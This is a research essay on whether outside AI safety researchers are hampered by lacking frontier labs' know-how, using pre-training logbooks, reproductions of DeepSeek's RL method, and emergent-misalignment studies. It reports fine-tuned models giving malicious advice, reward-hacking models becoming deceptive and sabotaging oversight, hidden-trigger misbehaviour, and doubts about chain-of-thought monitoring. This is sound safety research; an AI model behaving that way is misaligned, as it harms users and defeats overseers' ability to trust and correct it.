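The run looked normal for two days, but at about one trillion tokens the new 3-billion-parameter model was scoring worse on tests than the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had at the same stage. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly. The team had already tested nearly every other change, so they suspected the way they had split the model's weights between pairs of GPUs. To check, they trained a model of SmolLM2's size with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The two GPUs in each pair should have started from different random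 numbers, but a bug had given both the same ones. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the run from the beginning.

The loss curve alone would not have revealed this bug. The team found it because they had saved checkpoints from an earlier model and knew how good a model should be at that stage. Outsiders can now get part of this advantage by downloading other teams' checkpoints, such as the 380 that the K2 team has released. Hugging Face advises teams to ask for such checkpoints.

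### What kind of knowledge the logs contain

Collins's five kinds fit this material fairly well, though not every case belongs neatly to one of them.

| Kind of knowledge | Example from training | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The logs and data mixtures of current frontier models | Inside the companies |
| Mismatched salience | Many monitoring tools plot only some of the steps and can hide a spike, but a newcomer who sees a smooth curve would not think to ask | In print, in the Falcon report |
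| Ostensive | Telling a harmless spike from a serious one on a chart | Partly in published charts, partly in numerical limits |
| Unrecognised | SmolLM2's data loader kept training fast, and the team learned that this mattered only after replacing it | In Hugging Face's training program |
| Uncognised | Possibly an engineer's sense of how far back to take a failing run | Still with the engineers, if it exists |

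The last row is the weakest, because the K2 engineers may have had a feel for how far back to go or may simply have gone further back until something worked. Logbooks are a poor place to look for this kind of knowledge, since people can record only what they notice. Hugging Face's "vibe testing" may be a better candidate. Staff chat with an unfinished model to find oddities that the test scores miss, and they cannot list in advance everything they are looking for.

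Most of the remaining know-how was tacit only for a time. The first team to meet a problem could not yet describe it, but within a few years the answer was in a report or a program. This weakens the third step of the argument about outsiders, that know-how passes only through personal contact. Soldaini did give Marin the tip personally, but the method was also in OLMo's public code.

Hugging Face thinks teams improve mainly by training models often, and its own staff had trained several before SmolLM3. It also thinks two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, but nobody seems to have tested whether newcomers with only the logs could do as well as an experienced team.

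The open projects also weaken the fourth step, that outsiders cannot rebuild know-how in time. The largest K2-Horizon model scored higher on one test of tool use than GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from the generation before GPT-6, though it did less well on expert-level science. Money is a more obvious barrier than know-how. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training a much smaller, 32-billion-parameter model for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at about $2.75 million.

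### Which of this bears on safety

Loss spikes, like broken machines, mostly delay training. In the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run, 184 of the 267 spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later threw away, so they had no effect on the finished weights. But faults in data and software can change what the model learns without disturbing the run.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of checks that Amazon uses before it trains newly released open-weight models further. It reports 61 problems across three training programs and five models. In 32 of them, the loss kept falling and nothing gave an error. For one model, the training program ignored the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model to stop. Another program swapped the rows and columns of some weights when it loaded OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The loss started at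 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

These faults can affect outside safety researchers because many of their experiments involve training open-weight models further. A researcher might train a bad habit into a model, measure how it behaves afterwards, and mistake the effect of a bug for the effect of the habit. To avoid this, she needs to know that a falling loss is weak evidence that training is working correctly, but she doesn't need a friend at a frontier lab. Amazon has built much of the necessary skill into software, in which a coding agent chooses and runs the checks and a person confirms each problem. Wen and colleagues say they will release the system.

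Hugging Face found a fault more relevant to safety by chatting with its unfinished model. The code that prepared the data had deleted every system message, which is where a developer gives a model standing instructions about how to behave. A model released with this fault might have ignored safety instructions, and an outside tester could have blamed the training method rather than the mistake in the data.

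Knowing the training data also helps people judge how far to trust a test score. Late in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team had accidentally trained it on the test questions. That would normally raise the score, but the training copy left out some notation used in the standard test, and the unfamiliar notation lowered the score instead. The model did much better with a different prompt. An outsider who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic. The team could find the real cause because it had the data, and it then repeated that stage of training with cleaner material.

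Outsiders have made mistakes of this kind. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies of reinforcement learning on open-weight models whose makers had not disclosed their training data. Rewards unrelated to the right answer could seem to improve a model as much as correct ones, because the test questions had already appeared in its earlier training data. These studies concerned mathematical ability, so they support only by analogy the second step of the argument, that some of the missing know-how bears on safety. The missing knowledge was also explicit, so publishing the training data was enough to prevent the mistake, and Ettinger and colleagues published the data for their own model.

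None of these documents shows a safety researcher reaching a false conclusion about a frontier lab's production model, but such a mistake would be hard to detect without the labs' logs. Companies sometimes publish more than a system card. Microsoft AI (2026) released a long technical report on how it developed MAI-Thinking-1, though it was written for publication and is not a running log.

When the OPT models behaved erratically on a set of language tests, *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) could cite the training accidents recorded in Meta's OPT logbook as a possible part of the explanation. Outsiders who get a strange result from Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra have no such record to consult.

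## Reasoning models and reproducing a method from a paper

Logbooks record how a team dealt with its own training problems. The spread of reasoning models is closer to Collins's TEA laser case, because some groups tried to build from a paper what another group had built, and a test score showed who had succeeded. In 2024 OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, trained with RL to write a long chain of thought, but kept the method secret. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method but left out details, which other teams then had to work out.

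### OpenAI keeps the method of o1 secret

OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, but does not describe the algorithm. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought, even from developers who paid for it. The programmer Willison expresses frustration at this in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. The reasons he quotes from OpenAI include "competitive advantage" and safety. On safety, the company wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and did not want to show that raw reasoning to users.

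In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris dates the start of the secrecy about ten months earlier, because a project called Q* existed at OpenAI by November 2023. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that most algorithmic secrets matter little for safety, but he makes an exception for this one. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique.

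This supports the first two steps of the argument about outsiders, that labs hold unpublished know-how and that some of it is relevant to safety. Someone planning in early 2024 how to oversee future models would have planned differently if she had known that these models would soon write out long reasoning that people could monitor. But a lab could have told her this in one sentence, so the knowledge was concealed rather than tacit.

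### What DeepSeek published and what it left out

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports a score of 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 for the December version of o1. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and the 2024 edition had thirty problems. DeepSeek had no description of OpenAI's method to copy, but it knew that such a model could be built. General Groves had said that the big secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be done. DeepSeek also had a head start, because its researchers had already published the RL algorithm they used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

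Anyone could download R1's weights, and the paper explained a good deal. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format, and the AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0. The paper also describes two approaches that failed: grading each step of the reasoning, and searching through many possible continuations as Go programs do. Reading about these failures probably saved others some time.

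*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, points out that DeepSeek did not release its training data or most of its settings. The first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper did not even give values for two adjustable numbers in the formula at the centre of the method.

In a side experiment, DeepSeek also applied its RL to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 on AIME after more than 10,000 training steps. Outsiders could start from the same weights and see whether they reached the same score.

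### How the DAPO team got from 30 to 50

A team from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried this. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B scored only 30. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details. On 17 March 2025, the team announced that it had scored 50, beating DeepSeek's 47 with half as many training steps, and released its code and data.

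In both GRPO and DAPO, the model writes a group of G answers to each problem. Yu and colleagues used 16. A program gives each answer a reward R of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not. The advantage of answer i measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over all the problems:

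$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} m_{i,t}, \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\big(r_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

T_i is the number of tokens in answer i, N is the total for the whole group, and m is what each token contributes. The ratio r is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, so 1.1 means the token has become 10 per cent more likely. Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens if the answer was better than average and lowers it if the answer was worse. The clip function limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one round. Because of the minimum, this limit applies only to moves in the rewarded direction, and a move in the wrong direction still counts in full.

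The largest gain came from a change called dynamic sampling. If 12 of the 16 answers to a problem are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

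This waste grows as the model improves. A model that solves a certain problem 95 per cent of the time will get all 16 answers right in about 44 per cent of groups (0.95 to the power of 16), and at 99 per cent this rises to about 85 per cent. Yu and colleagues made their program discard such groups and try more problems until it had a full batch of 512 with mixed results. The model had to write more answers, a drawback that *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also warns about. In the team's test, though, it reached the same score sooner because it needed fewer steps.

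Another change was meant to keep the model's answers varied. In plain GRPO, the answers in a group soon became nearly identical, which left little to compare. The team traced this to the clip, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one round. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. Unusual ideas therefore spread more slowly than familiar ones. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. Over ten rounds, the rare token could then reach about 0.12 instead of 0.06.

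The team also changed how much each token counts. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer. It therefore gave too little credit to good long reasoning and too little penalty to long stretches of gibberish. The formula above divides by the total number of tokens instead, which gives every token the same weight.

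The last problem was the length limit. The program cut off and penalized any answer that ran past it, even if the reasoning had been sound. Ignoring these answers helped at once. The team then introduced a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another and measured the score each time.

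| Training method on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Also ignoring answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
| Also raising the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Also adding the gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Also giving every token equal weight | 42 |
| Also using dynamic sampling (the full DAPO method) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own RL run | 47 |

The gain from each technique might have been different if they had been added in another order, since dynamic sampling came last and built on all the others. The test has only thirty problems, so the three-point lead over DeepSeek is about one problem, and it is safer to say that the result matches DeepSeek's.

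The team also probably did not find what DeepSeek had actually done. The original GRPO formula includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Yu and colleagues removed it, because a model that learns to reason at length has to drift a long way. DeepSeek later added an appendix to its report, which shows that it solved this problem differently in the Qwen run, keeping a small penalty but replacing the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. DeepSeek also trained on mathematics, code and science, while the DAPO team used 17,000 mathematics problems, rewritten where necessary so that every answer was a whole number that a program could check reliably. Some of the original gap between 30 and 47 may therefore have come from the data.

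All four changes are easy to describe in a paper, so they were not tacit once someone had found them, but finding them took practice. Yu and colleagues closely watched answer length, rewards and the variety of the model's choices, and they admit that results often differed from what careful analysis had led them to expect. Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek concealed its own solutions or thought them too minor to mention.

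### Turning the craft into measured rules

The DAPO paper gave other teams a recipe that worked on one model, but no way to predict whether it would still be the best choice in a longer run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wrote that the field remained "more art than science". They did most of the work at Meta, with co-authors at several universities, and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods. They found that one curve described most stable runs well:

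$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_C is the share of new problems that the model solves after C GPU-hours of training, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches. C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model that starts at 0.21 with a ceiling of 0.61, a C_mid of 2,000 and a B of 2 would reach 0.41 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 after 4,000 and about 0.59 after 8,000. Another 8,000 would add less than 0.02.

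A team can fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 50,000, and the model's results closely matched the prediction. An experienced engineer might have guessed this from the chart, but the formula lets someone without that experience make the forecast.

The study also separated changes that raise the ceiling from those that only help a model reach it sooner, which included many popular tricks. RL systems usually have one program to write the answers and another to train the model, and rounding can make the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the ratio r in the training formula. Calculating the final layer more precisely in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The Chinese company MiniMax had already published this fix.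 Before that, a team whose programs happened to calculate matching probabilities could have had better results than its rivals without knowing why, which is unrecognised knowledge in Collins's sense.

Even rules based on measurement took some judgement to apply. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, the more precise calculation made little difference to their 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one. DAPO's training formula first looked clearly worse than two newer ones, but within ScaleRL it reached a similar performance ceiling, though less efficiently. ScaleRL also drops problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, whereas dynamic sampling replaces them.

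Small experiments can be misleading, because a method that looks better in a short run may level off at a lower performance. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compares many of the same tricks on smaller models. According to Khatri and colleagues, a simple combination beat both GRPO and DAPO there. In their own study, they leave roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, and their first comparisons took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an older chip, that is $7,000 to $8,000 per variant. A university group could afford to test a few variants, but not to run the whole study.

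By 2026, outsiders had many open recipes for RL on problems with checkable answers. An updated edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains the ScaleRL curve alongside the older algorithms. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), which studies how best to divide the compute used to generate answers, relied partly on a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) still built on dynamic sampling. But the published rules cover only part of what frontier labs now do. Khatri and colleagues tested mathematics and some programming, and left models that act over many steps to future work.

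### Distillation passes on skill without explaining it

Distillation was a quicker way to get a reasoning model than repeating the RL. It trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 worked solutions from a version of R1, added about 200,000 other examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on them. The resulting model scored 72.6 on AIME, compared with 47 for the same base model trained with DeepSeek's RL.

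DeepSeek kept those examples private, but other groups could produce their own because R1 was public and showed its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe one project, Light-R1, that selected problems a small model often failed, collected R1's solutions to them and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 79,000 examples. The model scored 73.0, slightly above DeepSeek's distilled model. Another project, LIMO, reached 57.1 with only 817 carefully chosen examples, some written by human experts. Light-R1 and LIMO were two of the few projects that reported properly removing test questions from their data.

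Distillation transfers problem-solving skill from one model to another without any contact between their makers or a paper that explains the method. It does not transfer the skill of training a model by RL, and the engineers who run it may learn no more about RL than the British laboratory that bought a finished laser learned about building one. Rivals could not train on text they could not see, which helps explain why OpenAI mentioned competition when it hid o1's reasoning.

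The scores of open-weight models are therefore a poor measure of how much outsiders know. Suppose an open model matches what the best closed model could do six months earlier. Its developers are perhaps six months behind in method if they used their own RL, but they could be much further behind if they distilled a closed model. Shlegeris thinks that developers of open-weight models probably did use substantial distillation, and therefore that the gap in capability understates the gap in algorithms.

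DeepSeek has denied that R1's success depended on its rivals' outputs. The denial came in documents released with the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Nature published in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). The DAPO result is better evidence of what outsiders knew, because the team applied RL directly to a base model. DeepSeek had started from the same base model, so any AIME problems in that model's earlier training data would have helped both teams.

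### How long it took, and who could do it

The missing details in DeepSeek's paper delayed the DAPO team by about two months. DeepSeek had caught up with o1 four months after o1's release, or about fourteen months after the first sign of Q*. Rules for predicting how well a method would scale came nine months after R1. Even the longest of these delays is short compared with those in the nuclear programmes, and much of it came from secrecy or the time experiments take.

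These dates weaken the third step of the argument, that know-how passes only through personal contact. The DAPO paper thanks only colleagues at ByteDance and mentions no help from DeepSeek. Some contact is still possible, since engineers change jobs and acknowledgements don't record every conversation. But nobody has shown that contact was necessary, and the published formula, the open base model and a clear target score seem to have been enough for a skilled team.

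Whether the evidence supports the fourth step, that outsiders cannot rebuild know-how in time, depends on which outsiders one means. ByteDance trains its own large models. In each round of sampling, the DAPO team had its model write at least 8,192 answers of up to 20,480 tokens each; 8,192 answers of the maximum length would total 168 million tokens. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, excluding the base model, whose pre-training used about 27 times as much computing as the RL for R1-Zero. A doctoral student could not have paid for any of this. She could use the DAPO code as soon as the team released it, but if ByteDance had been as secretive as OpenAI, she would have had to wait until someone else with enough chips published a method.

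The team had also matched only DeepSeek's side experiment. The team's score of 50 was far below the 79.8 of R1, which started from a much larger base model and went through several more stages of training.

Matching a paper's score may not be enough for a safety researcher. Shlegeris wishes he knew more about how companies train their best reasoning models, especially whether rewards for the final answer also put pressure on the chain of thought, which could make it a less reliable record of the model's reasoning. He can't learn this from an open model with the same AIME score, because DeepSeek and the DAPO team reached nearly the same score with different recipes.

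## Emergent misalignment, a safety finding made outside the labs

In February 2025, researchers from several non-profits and universities reported that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions about other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad habit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published follow-up work. The original researchers did not need to know how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, which makes this the strongest case against the claim that outside safety researchers fall behind because they lack the labs' know-how.

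### Training a model on insecure code

In January 2026, *Nature* published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with simple programs, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the answer never mentioned. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, as the team had expected.

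The team then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for agreement with human values. The team discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model's output included a statement that AIs should enslave humans and, in reply to a user who complained of boredom, a suggestion to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs.

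To find the cause, the team changed one thing at a time. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on the same insecure code mostly produced none either when the users had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was deceiving someone. The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused most such requests but volunteered harmful advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

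Owain Evans, who supervised the project, offered an explanation two months later in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025). A helpful assistant, he said, is unlikely to write code with a hidden flaw, and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. It could in principle become malicious only about code, but nothing in the data rewards it for staying helpful elsewhere.

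### Stronger models and smaller ones

The rate of misaligned answers varied widely between models. The *Nature* paper's supplement reports almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Evans later suggested that weaker models may not understand why a hidden flaw is bad for the user. If the team had been able to train only weak models on this dataset, they might have missed the effect.

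Other data worked better on small models. In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues released three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. These datasets produced the effect in open-weight models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's own study of the effect, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), reports that with 14 billion parameters, 40 per cent of answers were misaligned and 99 per cent were coherent.

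| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Insecure code | Very few |
| GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Open-weight model, 14 billion parameters | Bad advice | 40% |

A doctoral student could afford to run these experiments, but not the RL runs behind DeepSeek's reasoning model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), each fine-tuning run used 4,100 examples and took 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU.

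The exact percentages deserve some caution. In *Nature*'s published peer reviews, one referee pointed out that on 48 further questions that the team had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3 per cent of the time. The team replied that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to those questions much more often, and argued that a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so rarely. The referee was still unconvinced of the paper's importance after a second round of review.

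### A public service and an odd question

The discovery was an accident. In an online exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley explained that the team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned habits. The team also asked these models how aligned they were with human values, and the models rated themselves much lower than the team expected. The team then checked whether the models really were misaligned.

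Outsiders had access to everything the experiment required. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, so the team could change GPT-4o without seeing its weights. They adapted the coding tasks from a 2024 paper on models with hidden triggers, led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Soon afterwards, another group repeated the training with the same data and OpenAI's default settings. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, their model said it would make kindness mandatory. Their report, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, disputes the original team's interpretation. But a model that misbehaves only some of the time can be expected to give a kind answer sometimes.

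OpenAI's unpublished training methods could still have caused the effect. Perhaps the company's post-training had taught GPT-4o good behaviour in a way that a little further training could completely reverse. Outsiders could not inspect that post-training, but they could test a model that had not been post-trained. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight base model from Alibaba and found misalignment there too. The base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, and the referee objected that this was too close to the training data. OpenAI could run a cleaner test on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and that version also became misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of pre-training and found that four models with different pre-training all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

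At least for emergent misalignment, this weakens the claim that the labs' unpublished know-how bears on safety, which is the second step of the argument about outsiders. OpenAI kept its training recipe for GPT-4o secret, but the effect did not depend on that recipe.

### Whether anyone had seen it coming

The team expected people to call the result obvious, so before publishing they surveyed researchers who did not know the outcome. The survey listed many possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Such a survey guards against hindsight bias, but it cannot show what every lab employee knew.

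One comment suggests that some insiders were less surprised. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that he had not expected bad code to have such broad effects, but that emergent misalignment itself was "not a surprising result to me". He reasoned that a chatbot's personality draws on characters in the model's pre-training data. However, he wrote this after the paper came out, and people outside the labs had discussed similar ideas for years.

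There is better evidence that OpenAI had not noticed the problem. For internal evaluations, the company used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request. While studying emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found that this model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without any prompting. They describe the behaviour as previously unknown and probably an unintended result of the helpful-only training. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans said that Anthropic had also used helpful-only models without realising that they were somewhat misaligned. The study he seems to have had in mind, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, came from a training programme for safety researchers that involved Anthropic, so it was only partly outside work.

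Staff at both companies had models with a related fault and did not recognise it. Working outside the labs may have helped the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, because a team building a coding product has little reason to train a model to write bad code and then ask about its values. But a lab's own safety team could have asked the same question, so the discovery is better evidence for the value of curiosity about a strange result than for the value of working outside a lab.

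Someone inside a lab may already have seen the effect and left it unpublished. In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues mention an unpublished project with similar results from reward hacking, but they don't say who ran it or whether it came before their paper.

### What OpenAI could examine

OpenAI published its study in June 2025, four months after the discovery. The company's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), credits existing research with showing the effect and presents OpenAI's work as an attempt to explain it.

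Wang and colleagues could examine GPT-4o's internal activity, which the discoverers could not. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed part of its pre-training data. They then compared the features before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked the 1,000, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Finally, they strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's answers changed.

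The most powerful of these features responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, but the model's answers became misaligned only once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. In a later post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI looked at features with the opposite effect.

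Outsiders could do much of this on open-weight models. Also in June 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues identified a "misalignment direction" in such a model's internal activity and used it to remove the bad behaviour. By August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) had reported the same pattern across several models, with features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play growing stronger and those for refusal and empathy growing weaker. Because outsiders had a partial explanation as soon as OpenAI did, this case counts against the fourth step of the argument, that outsiders cannot rebuild know-how in time.

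Outside researchers could not repeat OpenAI's experiments on its unreleased models. In these experiments, Wang and colleagues used RL to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad advice, and read its full chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote that it should adopt a "bad boy persona". Under RL, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. This difference had not appeared in ordinary fine-tuning, so an outsider with only those results would have had no reason to expect it.

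### How independent the discoverers were

Betley and colleagues were outsiders but not isolated. They thank an audience at Anthropic's alignment team for discussion and feedback, and OpenAI for computing credits. One author worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Turner and Soligo's co-authors included Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind.

These contacts make the case a poor test of the third step, that know-how passes only through personal contact. Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley made the initial finding, and nothing suggests that lab staff pointed them to it. But talking to Anthropic's researchers may have helped the team see which explanations to rule out. That would be a use of interactional expertise, and no one would have had to reveal a training recipe.

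The team also depended on what OpenAI chose to sell. When they replied to the referees in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 was still its newest model that outsiders could fine-tune. Talking more with lab staff would not have enabled the team to fine-tune GPT-5.

### Other outside findings, and how well they carry over

One accidental discovery is weak evidence of how often outsiders succeed, especially since failed projects are seldom published. Many of the other examples come from Evans's own group and its collaborators. In 2025 they described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers then chose owls about 60 per cent of the time. This worked well only when both models came from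 the same original model. Google DeepMind's alignment team later studied a similar effect in its Gemini models, some of which would not accept that the year was 2026. The habit passed from one model to another even after the team had filtered out examples of it. Evans thinks the cause was probably different, because the two Gemini models had been trained separately. The subliminal learning paper had co-authors from Anthropic, so it is not a purely outside finding.

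Evans's group also worked on activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal state in words. The first results were mixed, and the oracles sometimes made things up. Anthropic and open-source developers have since continued the work.

Labs may find that an outside result does not hold under their own conditions, and OpenAI's study contains a partial example. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning on bad answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. The dramatic answers in the original experiment were therefore partly due to its artificial data. However, Anthropic later found broad misalignment in a setting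 close to its production training.

Outsiders have also questioned the finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery depended on answer length, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through cycles of misalignment and recovery. OpenAI had reported a similarly quick recovery in GPT-4o after about 120 examples of secure code, but nobody has shown that answer length explains that result.

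*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a different doubt about such repairs. Common remedies, such as adding good data, can leave a model that passes simple tests but misbehaves in situations that resemble the bad training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question mentioned the maritime industry. Someone who knew about the fish recipes would know to test related topics. Outsiders testing a production model usually lack this knowledge of its training data because it is concealed, even though it is explicit.

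Researchers who test finished products don't have to ask whether their results carry over to those products. In a 2026 project on what it calls value leakage, Evans's group asked current models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models tended to give a lower probability to a user thinking of investing in Anthropic, but not to one considering Google or OpenAI. The group didn't need to know how Anthropic trained the models to find this bias, but it couldn't tell from the answers which part of the training had caused it.

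Evans told 80,000 Hours that his group lacks the labs' post-training tools, which makes it harder for them to study the reverse of emergent misalignment, where training on narrow good behaviour makes a model better in general. OpenAI, which has those tools, has since reported that rewarding a set of beneficial traits during RL improved a model's behaviour more broadly.

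## Safety training of production models and what outsiders cannot see

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment took a finished model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand bad examples and looked at what had changed. Companies train production models differently, so a safety result from such an experiment may not hold for those models. Outsiders have little information to judge whether it does. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), model training takes up about one page of more than 90. The older *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* names some kinds of post-training data, including human preferences and examples of tool use, but mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" without describing them.

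Research papers, including some by the labs, fill in more of the picture. These are the differences most likely to change a safety result:

| | Typical outside experiment | Production post-training | Possible effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One narrow set of a few thousand examples | A broad mixture of conversation, coding and agent tasks | Ordinary data may dilute a bad habit or confine it to certain situations |
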